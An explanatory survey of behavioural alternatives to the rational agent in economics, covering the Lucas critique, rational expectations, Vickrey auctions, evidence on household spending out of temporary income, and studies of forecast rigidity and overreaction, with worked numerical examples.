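# Behavioural alternatives to the rational agent in macroeconomic policy and mechanism design

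## What are microfoundations, and what does the standard rational agent assume?

A microfoundation is an assumption about individual behaviour that economists use to derive how a population will respond to a policy or rule. The usual choice is the standard rational agent, a person who maximises a stable utility function (a numerical score for how much the person wants each outcome), knows the rules in force, and forecasts with the correct model of the economy. Economists rely on this agent when they advise central banks on interest rates and governments on taxes, and in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for auctions, school admissions and similar systems. In several well-documented cases, people did not behave as the standard agent would, and economists have tried other assumptions.

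A central bank and an auction designer both set rules whose results depend on how people respond. The bank chooses how its interest rate will react to inflation, and the designer chooses how to determine who wins the object and what the winner pays. A response function gives what a person in situation x does under rule r, written R(x, r). For the bank, x might be a household's income, savings and debts, and R its spending this quarter. For the auction designer, x is what the object is worth to a bidder and R is the bid. The aggregate response is the distribution of R(x, r) across the whole population under rule r.

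Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, set out the problem in nearly this form for people who face an automated classifier, and allow several types of person, each with a different response function. Their definition does not require anyone to maximise anything, so a household that spends a tenth of every pay rise out of habit has a response function, just as one that solves a lifetime savings problem does.

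A designer who knew R for every possible rule could compare the results and pick the best rule. But designers only have data on how people behaved under past rules.

### The Lucas critique

In the 1960s economists advised governments with large statistical models of roughly this form:

next period's economy = F(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here θ is a list of numbers that modellers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To judge a new policy, they fed it into F and kept θ fixed. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that θ summarises people's decision rules, which people choose based on what they expect the government to do. A new policy gives them reason to decide differently, so θ changes and the old estimates mislead. This is the Lucas critique. Lucas found most of it implicit in earlier work by Frank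 Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth.

A small example shows the mechanics. Suppose the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, is half of surprise inflation:

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation has moved around an average of 2 per cent, and everyone expects 2. An economist plots the output gap against inflation, without measuring expectations, and finds that the line "gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1" fits well. The government asks what would happen if it ran inflation at 6 per cent. The economist puts 6 into the line and gets 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, so output should stay 2 per cent above normal for as long as the policy lasts.

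In the first year, while people still expect 2 per cent inflation, the forecast is right. Once they expect 4, the gap is 1. Once they expect 6, the gap is zero, and the country has 6 per cent inflation with ordinary output. If the government then returns to 2 per cent while people still expect 6, the gap falls to −2. The economist's line described the old period accurately, but its constant, −1, was −0.5 times the inflation rate people expected then, and the new policy changed what they expected.

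Policy can change the slope as well as the constant. Lucas derived an equation of this kind from the choices of individual sellers, each of whom sees the price in one market but not the general price level. A seller wants to produce more only if the local price has risen relative to other prices. Suppose sellers expected prices to rise by 2 per cent and one of them sees a rise of 6 per cent. If general and local price surprises have the same variance, the seller's best guess is that half of the unexpected 4 points is local. A seller who raises output by 1 per cent for each perceived local point will then raise it by 2 per cent, as in the example. If the government makes inflation erratic, so that general surprises have three times the variance of local ones, the seller attributes only a quarter of any surprise to the local market, and the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

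Ignoring expectations can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by treating it as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to lapse has an extra reason to buy machines now. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, and found that a credit that firms expect to end almost immediately would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. Lucas thought that slower adjustment by firms would probably lower these ratios, though not enough to make the difference small.

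The critique's logic is more settled than its practical importance. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) compares the conflicting tests. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique was of modest importance for models of monetary policy. Jesper Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual test cannot detect the problem in samples as short as those economists have. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer reported in 2003 that some models with forward-looking agents were less stable across policy changes than simpler backward-looking ones, even though the forward-looking models were supposed to survive such changes. By contrast, Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro (2020) trace the flattening of the Phillips curve, the estimated relation between inflation and economic slack, to central banks' success in stabilising inflation. This would be an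 example of the effect the critique describes.

The size and publicity of a policy change also matter. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats a defence that Eric Leeper and Tao Zha made in 2003: if a policy departs only modestly from past practice, the public may take a long time to notice, and the old estimates remain usable until then. Lucas had already partly answered this by pointing out that some changes, such as an explicitly temporary tax surcharge, alter behaviour at once. He added that even with the alternative approach, an economist can hope to predict the response to a rule that people know and understand, but not to a string of unannounced decisions.

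So the critique requires a model whose parts stay fixed when the policy changes. Economists usually look for those parts in preferences and technology, the "deep parameters". *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) acknowledges that their independence of the policy rule is a decisive assumption. Lucas's argument doesn't prove that the fixed parts must come from an optimising agent, and a persistent habit might change less under a new policy than a carefully estimated preference would.

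The search for microfoundations began before Lucas. Hoover (2010), in *Microfoundational Programs*, finds the earliest recorded use of the term in a 1956 article by Sidney Weintraub and distinguishes three research programmes, two of which predate the term. Lawrence Klein wanted to know whether aggregate data were compatible with the economic behaviour of individuals. Others asked whether a model of many separate markets could generate the regularities that macroeconomists observe. Lucas's programme went further, since its goal was to eliminate macroeconomics as a separate subject. Its models usually used a single representative agent in place of the population, and by the early 1980s it had set the standard for acceptable models.

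### Muth's market and rational expectations

In the inflation example, expectations "caught up" at an unspecified speed. Before the 1970s, economists commonly filled this gap with adaptive expectations, which are forecasts built from a fixed weighted average of past values. Lucas and Edward Prescott objected in 1971 that the resulting errors would be "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible" (quoted in Moll, 2024, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*). They took their remedy from *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961), which proposed that people's expectations are, on the whole, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, given the same information.

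Muth explained the idea with a single market for a crop that nobody can store. Growers decide how much to plant one season before they sell. Measure every price and quantity as a deviation from its normal level, and write p for the price, pᵉ for the price that growers expect when they plant, and u for a disturbance to supply such as the weather. Then:

demand = −βp

supply = γpᵉ + u

demand = supply

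The positive numbers β and γ say how strongly buyers and growers react to price. Setting demand equal to supply and solving for the price gives

p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β

A high expected price leads to a large crop and hence to a low actual price. Now impose rational expectations, which means that pᵉ must equal the average price that this very equation implies, given what growers know at planting time. Taking that average on both sides gives pᵉ = −(γ/β)pᵉ − E[u]/β, where E[u] is the disturbance that growers can foresee. Collecting the terms in pᵉ leaves

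pᵉ = −E[u]/(β + γ)

Suppose, for example, that β = 2 and γ = 1, and that growers know good weather will add 6 units to supply. If they all expect the normal price, 0, the price is −3. If they all expect −3, they plant less, supply rises by only 3, and the price is −1.5. Only a forecast of −2 comes true, because planting then falls by 2, supply rises by 4, and the price is −2. When nobody can foresee the disturbance, E[u] is zero and growers expect the normal price. Their forecasts are still wrong nearly every season, but they could not have predicted the direction of the error.

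By contrast, growers who expect last season's price to repeat plant 4 units more than normal after a price 4 above normal, and the price drops to 2 below normal. They then plant 2 units fewer than normal, and the price rises to 1 above normal. Economists called this the cobweb theorem and used it to explain cycles in hog prices. Muth objected that anyone who noticed the pattern could profit from it, by planting more when others cut back or by selling forecasts, and that such profits would vanish only when average expectations matched what economic theory predicted. The theorem also fit the hog data poorly, since the observed cycles lasted longer than it implied.

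The hypothesis assumes less than its name suggests. Muth did not claim that growers solve equations, that their forecasts are accurate or that they all agree. Individual mistakes do little harm to the theory so long as they are not strongly correlated. The hypothesis also assumes less than full-information rational expectations, which adds that people observe all the relevant current data. As Moll points out, it is very convenient for economists because the model supplies people's expectations, so they need not be measured. Economists have since measured them anyway, with surveys, and the results are much messier than the expectations that models supply. Moll objects that in models with many different households, forecasting becomes too hard for anyone to do.

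### An auction in which forecasts do not matter

A designer does not always need to know what people expect. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), William Vickrey considered a public agency that wants to trade a good at the competitive price. To find that price, the agency must ask sellers for their costs and buyers for their valuations, but both can gain by understating how much they would sell or buy. Vickrey found payments that would make honest reports profitable for each trader, though the agency would have to pay out more than it took in. He also found a much cheaper method for selling a single indivisible object.

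A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports or actions into an outcome. A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if telling the truth is a dominant strategy for everyone. In Vickrey's second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

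Take a bidder to whom the object is worth 10, and let m be the highest bid from anyone else.

- If m is below 10, a bid of 10 wins and gains 10 − m. Any other bid above m wins at the same price, and a bid below m throws the gain away.
- If m is above 10, a bid of 10 loses and costs nothing. Any other bid below m also loses, and a bid above m wins at a price that exceeds the object's worth.
- If m is exactly 10, the bidder gains nothing by winning and nothing by losing.

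Tying with m gives a chance of winning and a chance of losing, so it cannot beat the better of the two. The bidder should therefore bid 10, because no other bid ever does better and every other bid does worse for some m. For example, bidding 8 misses a gain of 1 when m is 9, and bidding 12 brings a loss of 1 when m is 11.

The argument works because the bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what the winner pays. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, a bidder who values the item at 10 can never gain by bidding 10, and how far below 10 to bid depends on the competition. Vickrey worked out the case in which all values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common maximum. With N bidders, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value, which for our bidder means 5 against one rival and 8 against four. That advice holds only if the rivals follow it too. The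 second-price rule removes this guesswork, and Vickrey listed the reduction in "mental strain" among its advantages.

The second-price auction still depends on some assumptions. Bidders must not collude, and they must trust the seller not to insert a false bid just below the top one. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids. Bidders must also understand the rule and follow the reasoning above, or accept someone's assurance that it is correct. Designers have since defined a stricter property, obvious strategy-proofness, for mechanisms whose best strategy is easier to recognise.

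### Four things to change

The standard agent combines assumptions that an economist can change one at a time. Four are enough for most purposes:

- constraints: what the person is able to do, for instance how much a household can borrow;
- information: what the person knows about the rule, the economy and other people;
- reasoning: how the person gets from that knowledge to a forecast and a choice;
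- motives: what the person wants.

Suppose the bidder who values the object at 10 bids only 7 in a second-price auction. She may have only 7 to spend. Perhaps nobody explained the payment rule, and she thinks winners pay their own bids. She may have read the rule correctly and still think a lower bid will get her a lower price. Or she may dislike outbidding a colleague.

If she lacks money or knowledge, she may still be choosing as well as anyone could in her place. With a budget of 7, any higher bid adds only cases in which she owes money she does not have. If she believes she will pay her own bid, it is sensible to bid below her value. Rationality in the economist's sense concerns how a person chooses given her constraints and information. The standard example from macroeconomics is Lucas's sellers, whose world he described as one of "rational agents, cleared markets, incomplete information".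 They mistake general inflation for a rise in their own relative price and produce more than they would with better data. Yet each seller draws the best possible inference from the one price he can see. Their expectations are rational in Muth's sense, although they do not meet the full-information version.

This defence has limits. When useful information is easy to get, an economist who says that people lack it should explain why they did not look. Their ignorance may be reasonable if attention takes time or effort; otherwise, their reasoning is at fault. A person with unusual motives can still be a perfect maximiser, but an economist who is free to invent motives can explain any bid, so evidence for a motive must come from outside the auction.

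The categories are easier to separate in theory than in data. Muth, who regarded rationality as an assumption that economists could modify, modelled a market where growers give too little weight to the latest news. He then showed that the same equation describes a market of unbiased growers, some of whom get the news a period late. If the growers as a group react half as much as they should, they may all be underreacting by half, or half of them may not have heard yet. Prices would be the same in either case, but a faster news service would help only if some growers were getting the news late.

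## Why does household spending respond to temporary income?

The standard rational agent spends only a small part of a temporary gain in income. Suppose a household with 40 years to live unexpectedly receives $1,000. It can borrow and save at 3 per cent a year, and it discounts future satisfaction at the same rate. Each extra dollar spent in a year brings less satisfaction than the one before, so the household does best to spread the money evenly over the 40 years. With interest, that allows it to spend an extra $42 a year.

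The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the share of extra income that a household spends within a given period. For this household it is 0.042 over a year and about 0.01 over a quarter. If its income instead rose permanently by $1,000 a year, it could spend the whole increase every year, and its MPC would be 1. Under this theory, called the permanent-income hypothesis, a household that learns in February of a payment due in May should adjust its spending in February and change nothing when the money arrives.

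The same reasoning leads to Ricardian equivalence, the claim that a tax cut financed by government borrowing has no effect on spending. Suppose the government borrows $1,000 per household at 3 per cent, sends out the money, and taxes households in ten years to repay the debt. Each household will then owe $1,344. If it saves the $1,000 at 3 per cent, it will have $1,344 when the tax is due, so it is no richer than before and its MPC out of the tax cut is zero. For this to hold, households must be able to borrow and save at the government's interest rate, and the later tax must fall on the people who got the money, or on heirs they care about, without changing how much they work or save. Households must also give the distant tax its full weight, which they would not do under cognitive discounting, where people shrink expected changes more the further off they are.

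### Can anything predict a change in consumption?

The Euler equation links an optimising household's spending now to its expected spending later:

E[u′(consumption next period)] = (1 + δ)/(1 + r) × u′(consumption now)

Here u′ is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which the household discounts the future. If r equals δ, and u′ falls in a straight line as consumption rises, the household expects to consume the same amount next period as it does now. Its consumption then changes only when it learns something new, so nothing it already knew can predict the change.

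Hall (1978), in *Stochastic Implications of the Life Cycle-Permanent Income Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on aggregate data and found that past income did not significantly predict changes in consumption, but past stock prices did. The stock price result formally contradicts the theory, but Hall still judged that the evidence favoured it. *A Reappraisal of Recent Tests of the Permanent Income Hypothesis* later used the same data and found that past income does help to predict consumption when both are in logarithms.

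A formal rejection leaves open how far the theory is from the truth. Campbell and Mankiw (1989), in *Consumption, Income, and Interest Rates*, therefore measured the distance. They supposed that a share λ of all income goes to people who follow a rule of thumb and spend whatever they receive, while the rest goes to permanent-income consumers. Then

change in consumption = λ × change in income + (1 − λ) × news about permanent income

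Comparing consumption growth with income growth isn't enough to estimate λ, the share of income that goes to rule-of-thumb consumers. Higher income today often arrives with good news about the future, and permanent-income consumers would respond to that news. Campbell and Mankiw therefore used only the part of income growth that they could predict from data at least two quarters old, because permanent-income consumers would already have adjusted to it. In US data for 1953 to 1986, a predictable 1 per cent rise in income came with a rise in consumption of about 0.5 per cent, so about half of all income seemed to go to rule-of-thumb consumers. The test could not show why these consumers spent as they did.

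### Tax rebates

In 2001 and 2008 the US government sent most households a one-off payment. The payment date depended on the last digits of the taxpayer's Social Security number, which are effectively random, so economists could compare households that got the money early with similar ones still waiting for it. The 2001 payments were mostly $300 or $600. *Income Shocks and their Transmission into Consumption* (2024) reports that David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles found households spent 20 to 40 per cent of this money on nondurable goods within three months. The 2008 payments averaged about $1,000, and Parker and other colleagues estimated that they raised total spending by 50 to 90 per cent of their value within three months. The government had announced both programmes beforehand, so the permanent-income hypothesis predicts no change in spending when the money arrived.

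These estimates shaped a generation of models, but there were early reasons for doubt. In surveys, only about a fifth of people said they would mostly spend the money. Total US consumption also barely moved in the summer of 2008, although disposable income jumped. Orchard, Ramey and Wieland (2025), in *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals*, calculated what would have happened in 2008 without the rebates if the high estimates were right. Spending on new motor vehicles would have fallen from $17 billion in March to less than $3 billion in June, then recovered to about $14 billion a month in August and September, just as the financial crisis was worsening. Actual spending in the lowest month of the recession was $12 billion.

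Part of the error came from the comparison between households. Suppose Ann gets her cheque in spring and Bob gets his in summer, and each spends an extra $300 in the season it arrives and then returns to normal. In summer, Bob's spending rises by $300 while Ann's falls by $300. A researcher who uses Ann to show what Bob would have done without a cheque will find an effect of $600. Orchard and colleagues also found that households tended to report a rebate just after unusually low spending, so an ordinary recovery looked like an effect of the money.

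Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, found a related problem in estimates from household shopping records. The original regression assumed a constant effect within each four-week period, so it gave the first week, when people spent most, three to five times its proper weight. The original estimates for 2001 used a category of "nondurables" that left out some services and included some durable goods. When Orchard, Ramey and Wieland (2026), in *Using Macro Counterfactuals to Assess Plausibility*, used the standard definition, the response nearly disappeared.

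| Rebate and data | Spending covered | Original MPC | Revised MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, household survey | nondurables | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.09, not statistically significant |
| 2008, household survey | all spending | 0.5 to 0.9 | about 0.3 |
| 2008, shopping records | all spending, scaled up from groceries and similar goods | 0.51 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.37 |

Even the revised figures for 2008 overstate consumption as economists define it, because a household that buys a car spends the money now but uses the car for years. After correcting for this, Borusyak and colleagues estimate an MPC of 0.08 to 0.11 for the first quarter, still about ten times the standard agent's 0.01. The two re-estimates differ on what people bought. In the household survey, the whole response was in motor vehicles. The shopping records, which contain no cars, show a small rise in purchases of food and household goods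 that ended within two to four weeks.

### Lottery prizes and ordinary pay

Lottery winners cannot adjust their spending before they win, so a rational winner should spend the annuity value of the prize, about 4 per cent of it a year. Fagereng, Holm and Natvik (2021), in *MPC Heterogeneity and Household Balance Sheets*, used income and wealth records to calculate winners' spending after more than 20,000 Norwegian wins. Winners spent about half of the prize in the calendar year of the win and about 90 per cent within five years. The first-year estimate ranges from 35 to 71 per cent, depending on how the researchers treated extreme cases. About 70 per cent of Norwegian adults play the lottery, and winners and non-winners responded almost identically to ordinary changes in income, which suggests that lottery players are not unusually keen to spend.

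People who won less than about $2,000 tended to spend all of it within the year, while those who won more than about $8,000 spent less than half on average. Older winners and those with more liquid assets, such as bank deposits, spent a smaller share. Net wealth made no difference once the researchers accounted for liquid assets and other characteristics. People with valuable houses but little money in the bank therefore spent their winnings more like poor people than rich people.

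Swedish tax records show a similar pattern for ordinary income. In *Identifying the MPC-Liquidity Gradient in High-Quality Data*, Carlsson, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) used each person's income in earlier and later years to separate permanent changes from temporary ones. They measured liquidity as cash-on-hand, meaning liquid wealth plus the year's income, relative to permanent income. The annual MPC out of temporary changes was about 0.7 for the tenth of people with the least cash-on-hand and 0.3 for the tenth with the most. When income changed permanently, spending changed roughly in proportion at every level of cash-on-hand, as the permanent-income hypothesis predicts, but the hypothesis does badly at predicting how spending responds to temporary changes.

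### Rational households with little cash

Greg Kaplan and Gianluca Violante proposed in 2014 that a rational household can be rich and still live from one pay cheque to the next. Their model distinguishes liquid wealth, such as a bank balance, from illiquid wealth, such as a house or a pension, which usually earns more but costs something to reach. *Limited-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2026) sets out a recent version, in which each household faces this budget:

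spending + new liquid balance + new illiquid balance = after-tax earnings + old balances with their returns − cost of moving money into or out of illiquid wealth

The illiquid balance cannot fall below zero, and the liquid balance cannot fall below a borrowing limit. Within these constraints, the household maximises expected lifetime utility, as the standard agent does.

Suppose illiquid wealth earns 5 per cent and a bank account earns 1 per cent. A household that keeps $10,000 in the bank for bad months then gives up $400 a year. It may sensibly put the money into a house instead, and accept that its spending will rise and fall with its income. If adding to its illiquid wealth costs a fixed $300, investing a $500 windfall makes little sense. The household already wanted to spend more than it could, so it spends most of the $500. A $50,000 prize is large enough to justify the fee, so the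 household saves much of it. This explains why the share of a prize that Norwegian winners spent depended on their liquid assets and the size of the prize, but not on their net wealth.

The average level of spending is harder to explain. Fagereng and colleagues built a model with these two kinds of wealth, a realistic career path for earnings and a wish to leave bequests, and it reproduced the differences between winners but not the high average MPC. Carlsson and colleagues, however, divide their estimates by 1.5 to allow for cars, furniture and other durables, which brings the average down to 0.32, close to what a standard model of this type implies. The Norwegian figure also includes durables, and dividing it by 1.5 lowers it from one-half to about one-third, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

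### People who could have saved

It is hard to tell from rebates and prizes whether a household can't borrow or doesn't plan ahead, because either kind would spend the extra income when it arrives. A predictable fall in income is a better test, since a household can prepare for it by saving, without having to borrow. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, studied the fall in income when US unemployment benefits run out, which in most states happens after six months. They followed 182,000 households using bank records from the JPMorgan Chase Institute.

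Nondurable spending fell by 6 per cent when people lost their jobs, by less than 1 per cent a month while they received unemployment benefits, and by 12 per cent when the benefits ran out. Grocery spending fell by 16 per cent at that point. In Florida the drop came after four months, when benefits ended there. In New Jersey many people received their last pay cheque and first benefit payment together, and they seem to have spent much of the extra money at once, although they could expect a lower income the next month.

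A rational household near its borrowing limit would have cut spending gradually, with no sharp drop when benefits ended. A sharp drop could still be rational if some people expected to find work just in time and got bad news when they didn't. The chance of finding a job rose from 19 to 26 per cent in the last month of benefits, but Ganong and Noel calculate that this rise would have to be more than twice as large to explain the fall in spending.

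Their alternative is present bias, a tendency to give the present extra weight over every later date. A present-biased person maximises

u(now) + β × [δ·u(next period) + δ²·u(the period after) + …]

where δ is the ordinary discount factor and β, which is less than 1, shrinks everything that is not immediate. Take β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and treat satisfaction as proportional to money. Offered $100 today or $110 next month, this person takes the $100, because the later sum is worth only $77 to them now. Offered $100 in twelve months or $110 in thirteen, they prefer to wait, since the values are $70 and $77. A year later they will change their mind. If they do not foresee this, they can plan every month to start saving the next month and never do it.

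Ganong and Noel matched the data with a mixed population in which about a third of those whose benefits ran out were strongly present-biased. Once these people reached their borrowing limit, they spent roughly what came in each month. The others were ordinary savers, who account for the slow decline in spending while benefits lasted. A version in which the short-sighted group was very impatient, with a low δ instead of a low β, fit almost as well. The evidence for short-sightedness is therefore stronger than the evidence for present bias in particular. Either kind of short-sightedness matters for policy, because people who don't save for the end of their benefits gain more from longer benefits. Ganong and Noel estimate that extending benefits does four times as much to smooth consumption as raising the monthly amount.

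### Money that expires

Neither borrowing limits nor present bias explains the results of another experiment well. For *Five Facts about MPCs*, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025) gave French households €300 on prepaid cards and observed their bank accounts. Some cards worked like cash, and on others any money left after three weeks expired. A household that would spend €300 on groceries and petrol in three weeks anyway can pay with the expiring card and leave its own money in the bank. The deadline should therefore not change its total spending, whether the household is patient or impatient.

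Recipients of the cash-like card spent an extra 23 per cent of the transfer within a month, and recipients of the expiring card spent an extra 61 per cent. Boehm and colleagues observed that people with expiring cards also often paid by other means while the card still had enough money on it. They seem to have treated the card as a separate fund for extra purchases, which behavioural economists call mental accounting. A government that wants quick spending could use this tendency, although the recipients might have preferred to save.

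The French MPCs were high even among people with plenty of liquid wealth, which is hard to explain by a shortage of cash. The Swedish records fit that explanation better, since among single people the MPC fell close to zero for those with the most liquid wealth relative to their income. Perhaps people treat a small, conspicuous gift differently from the usual changes in their pay. If so, an MPC measured in one setting is a poor guide to the MPC in another, even for the same household.

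### How an interest-rate cut reaches spending

When a central bank cuts its interest rate, the direct effect is that people bring spending forward because saving earns less, as the Euler equation implies. There is also an indirect, or general-equilibrium, effect. As people spend more, firms hire more workers and pay more in wages, and those incomes support further spending. In models with a single representative household, nearly all of the effect is direct, and Moll (2024), in *Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, calls the indirect part "tiny".

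Suppose a rate cut makes permanent-income households want to spend an extra $10 billion this quarter, before their incomes change. That spending becomes income for households, which spend a hundredth of it if their MPC is 0.01. Total spending rises by 10/(1 − 0.01), or $10.1 billion, of which only 1 per cent comes through higher incomes. Now suppose, as in Campbell and Mankiw's estimate, that half of all income goes to people who spend what they receive and ignore interest rates. The direct effect halves to $5 billion, but the average MPC rises to 0.505. Total spending still rises by $10.1 billion, or 5/(1 − 0.505), but just over half of the increase now comes through higher incomes.

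Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models do this calculation for a whole population whose incomes and wealth differ, in an economy where prices adjust slowly. They are hard to solve, partly because their households have rational expectations. In the 2018 baseline version by Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Violante, about four-fifths of the rise in consumption after a rate cut was indirect. This share is larger than in the simple example partly because the full model has more channels, including investment by firms and the government's budget. Moll (2020) concludes that a central bank in such an economy has less precise control, because the result depends on how labour markets, financial markets and the finance ministry respond.

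Present bias also changes the direct effect of a rate cut. David Laibson, Peter Maxted and Moll modelled homeowners who can take out a new, larger mortgage when rates fall and keep the difference in cash. Present-biased homeowners spend more of this cash, which makes the rate cut more powerful, but it takes longer to work because they keep putting off the paperwork. The model left out general-equilibrium effects, so it cannot show how much total spending would change.

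Ricardian equivalence also fails in HANK models because households that are short of cash spend part of a tax cut even if they will repay it later. But general-equilibrium effects can shrink the response. Car prices rose when the 2008 rebates went out, and in the model of Orchard and colleagues, higher prices led other households to postpone buying cars. In that model, total consumption rises by 40 cents per rebate dollar if households spend 30 cents of it on nondurables, but by less than 10 cents if they spend the 30 cents on durables such as cars. For the actual 2008 rebates, their preferred estimate is 6 cents.

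## How do people's forecasts differ from rational expectations?

Economists can test rational expectations by checking whether forecast errors follow a pattern. A wrong forecast alone does not show that expectations are irrational, because even the best forecaster will meet surprises. But a forecaster who knows that she usually guesses too low after oil prices rise should raise her guess when they rise. If her expectations are rational, nothing she knew when she made a forecast should predict her error.

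The data come from surveys such as the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which has collected predictions of inflation, output and other variables from about 40 forecasters each quarter since 1968. Researchers used to compare the forecast errors with data that were public when the forecasts were made, such as past inflation or interest rates, and they often found a pattern. But anyone who tries enough variables will find one by chance, and a pattern doesn't show whether forecasters reason badly or reason well from incomplete information.

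### A test based on revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used theory to choose a single predictor, the latest revision of the average forecast:

x − F = c + β × (F − F₋₁) + chance

Here x is the inflation rate that eventually occurs, F is the current average forecast of x, and F₋₁ is the average forecast of x made one quarter ago. Under full-information rational expectations, β is zero. If β is positive, inflation tends to exceed the forecast after an upward revision, so the average forecast moved in the right direction but not far enough.

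Two theories predict a positive β even though every forecaster in them is rational. In the sticky-information theory of Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter and keep their old forecasts. The others learn everything and switch to the full-information forecast, E. The average is then

F = (1 − λ)E + λF₋₁

Solving for E and subtracting F from both sides gives

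E − F = λ/(1 − λ) × (F − F₋₁)

Actual inflation differs from E only by a surprise that nobody could have predicted, so β = λ/(1 − λ).

In noisy-information theories, everyone updates every quarter but nobody sees the economy clearly. Take a forecast of the current quarter's inflation. Each forecaster receives a private signal, equal to x plus some noise, and moves a fraction G of the way from the old forecast to the signal. The noisier the signals, the smaller G should be. Across many forecasters the noise averages out, which leaves

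F = Gx + (1 − G)F₋₁

x − F = (1 − G)/G × (F − F₋₁)

So β = (1 − G)/G. At longer forecast horizons, later shocks add to the error but do not change β. The degree of information rigidity is λ in the sticky-information theory and 1 − G in the noisy-information theory. In both, it equals β/(1 + β).

For SPF inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, which implies a rigidity of 1.23/2.23, or 0.55. If information is sticky, 55 per cent of forecasters do not update their forecasts in a given quarter, and the average forecaster updates every six to seven months. If information is noisy, forecasters give new information 45 per cent of the weight they would give it if it were free of noise. Either way, when news justifies raising the forecast from 2 to 4 per cent, the average forecast rises only to 2.9 per cent.

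The noisy-information theory fits professional forecasters better than sticky information does. Few of them leave their forecasts unchanged for months, and the estimated rigidity differs between variables, whereas sticky information implies the same rigidity for all of them. Another possible explanation is that forecasters revise slowly to tell their clients a consistent story, which would produce the same regression result. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar patterns among consumers, who have no clients.

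Rigidity also changes over time. It fell during the turbulent 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983 and 1984, and rose again as the economy calmed. Forecasters also showed little rigidity just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when nobody could miss the news. A central bank that stabilises the economy may therefore make people slower to notice the next shock. For the same reason, λ and G cannot safely be treated as "deep parameters" in Lucas's sense, because policy can change them.

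### Individuals overreact while the average underreacts

If forecasters use their noisy signals as well as they can, a forecaster's own revisions should not predict that forecaster's errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, tested this with 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) and Blue Chip, a survey of financial institutions. When they regressed forecast errors on revisions, the coefficient β was positive in 17 series for average forecasts but negative in 14 for individual forecasts. A negative β means that forecasters who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too far.

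| Variable | β, average forecast | β, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government consumption | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Yield on top-rated corporate bonds | −0.01 | −0.22 |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |

In these SPF figures, the individual estimate for inflation and the average estimates for government consumption and bond yields are not significant at the 5 per cent level. Individuals clearly underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

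Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with diagnostic expectations, which build on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The participants read about Linda, who had campaigned against discrimination as a student. Most thought it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Feminists are much more common among former student activists than among other people, and the participants seem to have let this contrast inflate the probability. A diagnostic forecaster makes the same mistake with news:

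believed probability ∝ correct probability given the news × (correct probability given the news ÷ probability without the news)^θ

When θ is zero, the forecaster is rational. When θ is positive, she exaggerates the chance of whatever the news has made more likely. If the probabilities follow bell curves of equal width, her forecast is

rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − forecast without the news)

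The average estimate of θ is about 0.5, so forecasts move half as far again as they should.

An example shows how individuals can overreact while the average forecast underreacts. Suppose inflation next year will be either 2 or 4 per cent, with equal chances, and everyone starts with a forecast of 3. Each forecaster then receives a private signal that is one point too high or too low, again with equal chances. A signal of 5 means that inflation will be 4, a signal of 1 means that it will be 2, and a signal of 3 is useless. A forecaster who sees 5 should move from 3 to 4, but under the last formula, with θ = 0.5, moves to 4.5.

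Suppose all forecasters start by predicting inflation of 3, and it turns out to be 4. Half see a signal of 5 and raise their forecasts to 4.5, while the other half see a signal of 3 and don't change theirs. The average forecast rises by 0.75, to 3.75, which is 0.25 too low, so β for the average forecast is 0.25/0.75, or one-third. The forecasters who raised theirs did so by 1.5 points and overshot by 0.5. Those who stayed at 3 are too low when inflation is 4 and too high when it is 2, so their errors cancel out over the years. β for individual forecasts is therefore −0.5/1.5, or minus one-third. Rational forecasters with the same signals would have a β of 1 for the average forecast and 0 for individual forecasts.

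The average is too cautious because half of the forecasters learned nothing, and the overreaction of the rest only partly makes up for it. In this example θ would have to exceed 1 before the average overshot as well. (A forecast of 4.5 is plainly foolish when inflation cannot exceed 4, but with bell curves the mistake is harder to spot.)

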